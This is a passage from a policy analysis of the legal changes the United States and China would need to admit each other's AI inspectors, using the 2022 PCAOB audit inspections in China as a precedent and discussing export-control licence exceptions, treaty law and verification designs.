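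The protocol also let both sides hold to their principles, since American officials could tell Congress that they had complete access and Chinese officials could say that no foreign regulator had collected evidence without them.

### The first inspections

The inspectors started work on 19 September 2022, 24 days after the signing. They worked in Hong Kong, where the Chinese authorities brought them papers from the mainland. The PCAOB sent a team of more than 30 people, more than twice the usual size, to spend nine weeks inspecting KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm.

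The inspectors reviewed eight audits. They picked five at the start, then added one at each firm for which the firm had done part of another auditor's work. They chose the last after a firm disclosed new information on the first day. To test the agreement, the PCAOB selected from the kinds of audit that China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. Some sensitive files therefore remained open to inspection after the withdrawals in August.

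Inspectors read thousands of pages on site and asked for copies in two batches, one halfway through and one at the end. The PCAOB reported that it received everything on time and without redactions. Its investigators also took testimony from witnesses it had named in August. On 15 December it withdrew its finding against China, which reset the three-year countdown to delisting. Two weeks later Congress shortened the countdown to two years, so a new refusal would lead to delisting sooner.

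In its account of the same inspections, the CSRC emphasises that the Americans got the papers through the Chinese regulator and that Chinese officials took part in the interviews (Mondo Visione, *China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question Regarding Progress In China-U.S*, 2022). Neither side accused the other of breaking the agreement.

In May 2023, the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four of the audits it reviewed at KPMG's firm and in three of the four at PwC's. In these audits, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion, which does not prove that the companies' accounts were wrong. The PCAOB had also chosen audits partly for their risk, and its chair said that high deficiency rates were common in first inspections. Still, the earlier refusals of access had kept the PCAOB from discovering such problems. Its public reports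 do not name the audited companies, so it could publish the results without revealing whose files it had read.

### Changing the rule afterwards

These inspections took place while the 2009 rule was still in force. Chinese officials had published a draft replacement in April 2022, and Davis Polk noted that it no longer required Chinese regulators to lead on-site inspections or foreign regulators to rely on their results. The final version took effect on 31 March 2023, six months after the inspectors started.

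The new rule still requires a company to get approval before it gives auditors or foreign regulators any document containing state secrets or work secrets. A company or accounting firm must also get the Chinese authorities' consent before it cooperates with a foreign inspection, and work papers produced on the mainland must stay there unless officials approve their export. China kept these requirements and did not change Article 177 of the Securities Law, but it began granting approvals.

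China's securities regulator, the CSRC, also changed its view of what audit files contain. In August 2022 a CSRC official said that work papers "generally do not contain state secrets", personal information or large amounts of user data. That is plausible for most companies, but hard to reconcile with the earlier refusals to give inspectors access. The law firm Davis Polk expects listed companies to do much of the screening, by deciding what is secret before their auditors see it. A company that withholds too much could leave its auditor unable to check a contract. The evidence would then be missing from the audit file altogether, so the inspector would not see a redaction showing that something had been withheld.

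Some Chinese researchers thought the deal went too far. Che and Zuo (2023), of the University of Science and Technology of China, warned that important data could leave the country and that the PCAOB could pass it on. The second concern is justified, because the SEC can use what the PCAOB gives it to bring cases.

### Penalties and later access

In November 2023 the PCAOB announced its first penalties against Chinese firms since gaining access. PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms paid a combined $7 million because staff had widely shared answers to internal training tests. A smaller firm, Shandong Haoxin, and four of its staff paid $940,000 over a false audit report. In March 2024 the PCAOB penalised three partners at KPMG's Chinese firm. China had therefore accepted that an American body could punish Chinese accountants as well as inspect their work.

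In 2025 the main threats to the arrangement came from Washington. A House budget bill would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, which might have had to negotiate access again, but the Senate's procedural adviser ruled the provision out of order. In May, 23 state officials wrote to the SEC about delisting Chinese companies, according to the Utah State Treasurer (2025). In another letter published by the same office, critics cited the deficiencies from the first inspections to question whether Chinese companies belonged on American exchanges at all. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that admitting inspectors had given opponents of Chinese listings new evidence without removing the threat of delisting.

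Access has nevertheless continued. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first visit by a head of the organisation. He watched his inspectors work in Shanghai and met the CSRC's chairman and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) notes that Washington was again scrutinising the agreement. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards in China and that cooperation depended on full access.

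The inspections may become less intrusive. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that Logothetis wants inspectors everywhere to spend less time on individual files and more on how firms control the quality of their work. That would expose fewer Chinese secrets, but inspectors would depend more on what firms report about themselves.

### From company accounts to AI models

The audit case is good evidence that Chinese secrecy and data laws do not by themselves prevent foreign inspection. A Chinese regulator handed files to a foreign enforcement body, allowed it to question Chinese staff, and let it pass the information to another agency, without a new statute and before China had replaced the 2009 rule. China took 13 years to decide to allow the inspections, but they started less than a month later. The United States took three years after ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention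 to open its chemical plants to inspection.

An intermediary like the CSRC would also help the director of the Chinese laboratory. American critics saw the CSRC's role as a way for Beijing to slow or filter the inspections, but it protected the accountants, who gave evidence at interviews their own government had arranged. The staff of the consultancies that police raided in 2023 had no such protection. If a Chinese ministry collected the laboratory's files and attended the interviews, the director would have much less reason to fear being charged later with supplying intelligence.

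That arrangement would be riskier for inspectors in AI than in accounting. They can check an audit file against bank records, invoices and the memories of the people who prepared it. If a ministry handed them training code in Hong Kong, they could not tell from the code alone whether it was the code the laboratory had run. They would have to match it against logs and weights, preferably on the laboratory's own machines. The audit procedure would suit the hypothetical team's chip inventory, power records and written test results fairly well, but not the code and weights, partly because a "view only" session protects an identity number better than a training method.

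Secrets are also harder to keep out of the material an AI inspector would review. An auditor can often confirm that a customer paid without recording what the product was for, but a laboratory can't remove its unpublished methods from its training code. The CSRC could say that audit papers generally contain no state secrets, but no Chinese official could easily say that about a leading model's code.

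Sensitive companies could leave the New York exchange, and the PCAOB then had no reason to inspect their future audits. Losing that access was acceptable because the PCAOB's job is to protect people who buy shares in the United States. If the laboratories that are most advanced or most closely tied to the military could leave an AI agreement in the same way, inspectors would lose access where a violation would matter most.

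An AI agreement would also lack an equally convenient threat. The United States already denies China its most advanced chips, and offering them as a reward would give China the computing power that the agreement was meant to limit. American laboratories do not offer their leading models in mainland China, so Beijing could not threaten to take much business away from them. Neither government could use a stock exchange rule to force the other to admit inspectors, and each would admit them mainly to learn what the other was building.

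According to China Justice Observer, the CSRC says the protocol lets each side inspect relevant firms in the other's jurisdiction. But American inspectors have done almost all the inspecting, because very few American companies list their shares in China. The United States therefore never had to decide whether to let Chinese officials read American files, question American staff and send the results to an enforcement agency in Beijing. Under an AI agreement with the same terms, it would face that decision from the first visit.

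## What an AI inspection agreement would have to change

American audit inspectors got the files they sought in China without a new statute because Chinese officials already had the power to approve the visits. Similarly, the US Commerce Department could change its own rules to let the six inspectors see most of what they want at a willing commercial laboratory. But the Senate or Congress would have to act to force an unwilling laboratory to open its files or to let the inspectors see Restricted Data.

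### When an agreement becomes law

A treaty binds the United States towards other countries, but it doesn't necessarily change what an American company may or must do. Courts apply a treaty directly only if it is "self-executing", meaning that it becomes domestic law without further legislation. Otherwise Congress has to pass a statute first.

The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death without telling him that he could ask his consulate for help. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of about 50 other Mexicans, and President Bush told state courts to comply. The US Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's order bound Texas, which executed Medellín that August. The Court reasoned that the treaties involved were not self-executing, that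 Congress had passed no law to carry them out, and that the president could not make them domestic law on his own.

A court would probably treat a clause saying that each country "shall admit inspectors" as the same kind of promise between governments. The Senate could declare an AI treaty self-executing, and the treaty would then override earlier statutes that conflict with it. But the Senate usually declares treaties non-self-executing, and the accepted view is that a treaty cannot create a crime or spend money by itself. Even with a self-executing treaty, Congress would need to pass a statute to penalize inspectors who leak and to compensate laboratories.

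The president can also sign an executive agreement without Congress. Such an agreement can't override a statute, but for export control it often wouldn't need to, because Congress left most of the details to the executive. But under a 1961 arms control law, only a treaty or an act of Congress may oblige the United States to limit its "armaments" in a militarily significant way. It is unclear whether an AI model is an armament, and senators would raise the question if the agreement capped military models.

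Congress could instead approve the agreement and change the law in a single act, as it did for the USMCA trade agreement. That takes a majority in each house, though opponents in the Senate can usually insist on 60 votes. A treaty needs 67 if every senator votes. A single act would also avoid the gap between ratification and legislation that helped keep chemical inspectors out of private American plants for three years.

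An inspection statute would also have to provide for changes made to the treaty after ratification. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body may change the training thresholds immediately for up to 30 days, and amendments take effect once the United States and China agree. But in 2006 a federal appeals court held that decisions made by members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, after the United States had ratified it were not law that American courts could enforce. The statute could, for instance, have BIS adopt each new threshold as a rule.

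China's constitution doesn't settle whether treaties override statutes. Under a 1990 law on treaty procedure, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, decides whether to ratify the most important treaties and any that conflict with Chinese law. The State Council can approve most other agreements itself. Negotiators could probably use this faster process by leaving every existing approval requirement in place and having ministries promise to grant the approvals. The inspectors would depend on those ministries for approvals throughout the agreement.

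Ratification would not end that dependence entirely. Under Article 31 of China's 2023 Foreign Relations Law, carrying out a treaty must not harm the country's sovereignty, national security or public interests. An official could cite that article to stop a visit even if the legislature had ratified the agreement.

### One change for each barrier

| Barrier | Cheapest change | Who can make it | How to reverse it |
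|---|---|---|---|
| US: licences for controlled chip technology | A paragraph for AI inspectors in Licence Exception GOV | BIS | BIS can suspend it without notice |
| US: is-informed letters | An exemption for inspectors in each letter | Commerce secretary | Another letter |
| US: military data under the ITAR | Authorisation for each visit; Chinese inspectors would probably also need a presidential waiver of a 1990 sanctions law | State Department and president | Withdraw the authorisation |
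| US: ordinary classified information | A foreign-disclosure decision or a less secret version | The agency that classified it, or the president | Stop further disclosure |
| US: Restricted Data | An agreement that names the data inspectors must see | President, with the Senate or Congress | A new statute or withdrawal |
| US: the laboratory's right to refuse | An inspection law with a warrant procedure | Congress | A new statute |
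| US: other companies' secrets, and losses from leaks | A legal duty to disclose and a compensation scheme | Congress | A new statute |
| US: the rule on bulk personal data | A sentence in the agreement that authorises access | The negotiators | Withdrawal, or a new Justice Department rule |
| China: state secrets | Advance approval for whole categories of material | Central ministries and the secrecy administration | Withdraw the approval |
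| China: prosecution after an approved visit | A binding interpretation that approved disclosures are lawful | Standing Committee | A new interpretation or statute |
| China: technology exports | An exclusion or standing licence for inspections | Commerce and science ministries | A new notice |
| China: data exports, and requests from foreign authorities | Standing approval for the inspectorate's requests | The internet regulator and other authorities | Withdraw the approval |
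| China: the laboratory's right to refuse | A regulation that obliges it to admit inspectors | State Council | A new regulation |

Without action by Congress, a president could arrange a voluntary inspection of a commercial laboratory's chips, code, weights and unclassified test results. This inspection would be substantial and could start within weeks. But the laboratory would have no special right to compensation if an inspector leaked its methods, so few boards would consent without some other inducement.

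China needs its legislature for only one row of the table, and even there the leadership could instruct police and prosecutors informally. China's changes are therefore quicker to arrange but harder for outsiders to check. An American laboratory could read the new paragraph in the EAR, but an American negotiator might never see the approval that the Chinese laboratory's director was relying on. The agreement should therefore require each government to show the other its approvals before the first visit.

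Each government might also wait for the other to act first. BIS could address this by making its exception apply only while China admits the matching team on similar terms.

### A licence exception for AI inspectors

The chemical weapons paragraph of Licence Exception GOV is a good starting point because it covers technology as well as goods. For AI, the exception might read as follows:

> A laboratory may release technology, source code or software to an accredited AI inspector without applying for a licence if (1) both governments have accepted the inspector; (2) the agreement or the inspection plan for the site lists that kind of material; (3) the release takes place at the site, or on equipment that both governments have approved; and (4) the inspector has promised in writing to use the material only to check compliance. The inspector may take home her findings but no copies of the material.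 She may use what she remembers only in her report and on later inspections. The exception applies whatever her nationality, and it overrides restrictions on particular users, except those on military intelligence. It does not cover classified information or ITAR data.

The sentence on particular users is needed because a licence exception does not override the EAR's rules on listed organisations and dangerous end users unless the rules provide otherwise.

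Under the first condition, the US government could keep out every Chinese inspector by never accepting one. To prevent this, the agreement could require each side to accept a minimum number of people from the other's list, and could count a person as accepted if there is no response within 30 days.

The host could also use the inspection plan to obstruct inspectors. If a training log refers to a file the plan doesn't list, the exception doesn't cover that file, and a dishonest laboratory could arrange its code to exploit this. Extending the exception to anything a listed file refers to would solve the problem, but would open much of the codebase to inspectors. As a compromise, the American escort could decide within a few hours whether to allow access to the file and record any refusal in the inspection report, where the other side will see it.

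An inspector could also exploit the exception. A Chinese inspector might claim that she has to study a chip's full design to rule out a back door. She could then learn how to build the chip and join a Chinese chip maker a year later. Banning inspectors from such jobs for several years would help only if China enforced the ban, and it would have little reason to do so.

Permission to take findings home is the hardest part to limit. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body must give Washington and Beijing everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. An American export official would therefore have to treat any release to that body as a release to the Chinese government. The exception would have to define findings narrowly, for example as whether a run stayed below the threshold and used only approved methods, and the treaty would have to let the technical body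 withhold the rest.

### A clause against is-informed letters

BIS could write the exception perfectly and still stop a visit with a letter, as the June letter to Anthropic showed. A protective clause could read:

> BIS will not use a letter to an individual company to stop an accredited inspector's access during an inspection. If the commerce secretary finds an urgent danger that officials did not know of before the visit, the secretary may suspend access to a named item for up to 14 days. The United States must give the inspectorate written reasons within 24 hours, keep the item sealed and unchanged, and offer another way to check the same point. The secretary may not renew the suspension on the same facts.

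The clause allows a short suspension because some dangers will be real. Officials might learn during a visit that a model can write attack code that nobody expected of it, and no government would promise to let a rival's nationals keep testing it.

Officials could get round this wording in several ways:

- BIS could issue a published rule overnight instead of a letter.
- It could send the letter to the laboratory's cloud provider or chip supplier.
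- The State Department could try to put the model on its list of defence articles, to which the clause doesn't apply.
- The president could use emergency economic powers.

The drafters should therefore word the agreement to prevent any new government restriction from interrupting an inspection, instead of naming the letter. They should also require the laboratory to keep the model available to inspectors. Otherwise, even if the letter exempted inspectors, the laboratory might end the inspection by switching the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June.

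BIS could adopt this clause by rule, but it could repeal the rule as soon as it wanted to send a letter. A statute would be more secure. The statute would also have to let the laboratory go to court quickly, because Congress exempted export control decisions from the usual law on challenging agencies. Without that provision, the officials the clause is meant to restrain would decide for themselves whether to follow it.

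The Chinese version would have to address the possibility that officials decide after a visit that the material was secret. It could provide that a disclosure the authorities approved beforehand remains legal even if they later classify the material. It should also bar the commerce ministry from using its catch-all power under Article 12 of the Export Control Law to halt an approved inspection.

### Inspections that need fewer changes

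Some inspection designs avoid the legal problem by showing foreigners less. Scher and Thiergart discuss trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that run only code both sides have approved and reveal the sensitive data to neither. Showing inspectors only a test score avoids the deemed-export rule and most data rules, though in China the score itself may be a state secret. The result is less credible, however, because the inspecting side must trust the hardware, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a determined state. Chinese experts would therefore ask to see the chip's design, and showing it to them would raise the licence problem again.

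Their proposal to limit the connections between chips would require less disclosure. Engineers could link 128 chips closely but give the group only a slow connection to the rest of the data centre. That connection could carry a model's written answers but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange during a big training run. Inspectors would need to see and monitor the cables, but they wouldn't need to see any code. The method avoids most of the rules on software and unpublished training methods, but it can't detect research on a few chips or training at an undeclared site.

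Rerunning a sample of a laboratory's work in a data centre that both sides trust can add to the legal problems. If that data centre is in a third country, the laboratory has to export its code, data and perhaps weights. The EAR's encryption exemption covers the files in transit, but the computer has to decrypt them to run the job.

Choosing inspectors by nationality would avoid some licences. A team of Britons and Canadians could read nearly all the unclassified material at the American laboratory, needing at most an existing licence exception, and US permanent residents could read it without one. The laboratory could still refuse them access, and secrecy law would still exclude them from classified results. Beijing would also have to trust citizens of two American allies to report on what it most wants to know. It could propose inspectors from friendly countries for inspections in China,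 but this would remove almost no barrier because Chinese secrecy law doesn't exempt them.

Belfield's proposal would keep foreign inspectors out of laboratories. Each country's own regulator would supervise its companies, and an international agency would check whether the regulators do their job properly. Export rules would not apply to an American official reading American code. National auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to reply in time might be running an undeclared training run, but the challenge would not reveal what the chip was computing. This system might satisfy countries that already trust one another's regulators, but the United States and China would each be relying on a rival's officials to report that rival's violations.

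A government can also monitor AI work from outside. Wasil and colleagues list methods that don't need the inspected state's permission, including satellite images, customs records and financial intelligence. These methods need no legal exemption because the laboratory discloses nothing. They can reveal large buildings and unusual purchases, but a state could hide a data centre underground or beside a power plant, and satellite images can't show what a known data centre is computing. The list also includes whistleblowers, whom secrecy laws affect most. A Chinese engineer who reported a hidden training run could face prison for supplying intelligence.

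Connection limits and chip counts look like the best choice for a first agreement, because they would let inspectors answer a useful question with few changes to the law. They would be a poor basis for an agreement that restricted research.

### What the draft treaty leaves out

The treaty text by Scher and colleagues protects whistleblowers by voiding confidentiality agreements that would silence them, forbidding criminal and civil cases against them, and offering them asylum. It gives no equivalent protection to a laboratory that shows controlled code to an inspector, or to the inspector who reads it. An employee who secretly reported a violation would therefore have a clearer defence than a director who opened the same file for an inspection under the treaty.

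The paper discusses export law mainly as a way to stop dangerous AI research from spreading. It suggests that the United States could use the deemed-export rule, the ITAR and a 1951 law on secret inventions for this purpose. Doing so would also keep training code from the inspectors unless they were exempt. The draft requires states to pass laws that punish forbidden research, and it should also require them to pass laws that permit inspection.

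Its deadlines would also require domestic law to be ready in advance. States would have 120 days from entry into force to register their chip clusters and move them to declared sites, and 24 hours to open a suspected site after a decision to inspect it. An American judge could probably issue a warrant in a day, but only if a statute already specified what the government had to prove.

Under the draft treaty, a challenge inspection needs consensus among the members of the executive council, initially the United States and China, so either can block an inspection of its own territory. Both governments must also approve the inspection team. These terms would make the treaty easier to accept, but a state with something to hide could refuse an inspection without breaking the agreement or citing any secrecy law.

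The draft also provides for American and Chinese auditors who work permanently inside high-risk organisations, and for interviews with researchers. An embedded auditor would hear unplanned conversations every day, so a licence listing particular documents would not be enough. The exception would have to cover whatever she learned through her work, much as the chemical weapons paragraph covers what inspectors see or hear at a plant.

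### Promises made in 2026

AI companies' promises in autumn 2026 created no legal route for foreign inspectors. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match this. The pledges would help with consent, but a company can't exempt its guests from export law. A foreign evaluator who read a controlled design would need the same licence as one of the six inspectors, and another letter like the one in June would end her access too.

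On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that provides for outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, so an audit firm that employed foreigners would still have to follow the ordinary rules.

The dialogue between the U.S. and Chinese governments has modest aims. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two sides would meet by November. According to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The exchange of views would not give foreigners a right to enter either country's laboratories.

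Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Officials can compare general methods without much legal difficulty, but they would face the same secrecy laws as the inspectors if they compared questions from classified tests of models' hacking or nuclear capabilities.

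The incident channel avoids most of the barriers because each company would report to its own government, which would then decide what to tell the other government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Staff who learned to exchange sensitive reports safely would be useful to a later inspectorate, but while working in the channel they would be checking only what the other government chose to tell them.

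### The case for keeping the barriers

Many American officials would object that these laws work as Congress and the president intended. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats export controls, intellectual property protection and security screening as essential tools against foreign adversaries, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). The executive order of June 2026 also aims to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", as quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). An inspector from Beijing who reads training code seems to be just the kind of person these policies are meant to keep out.

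The risk is also unequal, because the country with the better methods loses more when inspectors learn them. If an inspection agreement collapsed after two years, the United States could cancel the licence exception in a day, but Chinese inspectors would remember what they had learned. VOA reports that Trump doesn't want to share the American lead, and that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the present relationship allows.

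Scher and Thiergart, who favour verification, accept part of this argument. They wrote in 2024 that an agreement might be unnecessary, at least for a while, if strict chip controls and very good security for model weights preserved the American lead. The US government could then regulate its own companies and would not need to inspect foreign laboratories.

The objection therefore depends heavily on how secure that lead is. McGuire himself says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If it can, then by keeping inspectors out of its own laboratories the United States also gives up the chance to inspect Chinese ones, and it might learn of a dangerous Chinese model only after someone had used it. Export control is meant to serve national security, and a government could reasonably decide that knowing what its rival is training is worth some loss of secrecy.

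The argument is also much stronger for chip designs and unpublished training methods than for chip counts. The designs and methods would help a competitor for years, so a cautious government should show them only if an agreement can't work without them. A chip count reveals far less. The barriers to sharing it are mostly the laboratory's right to refuse and, in China, the fear that an official will later call the count a secret. Both governments could remove those two barriers without changing their export controls on chip designs.
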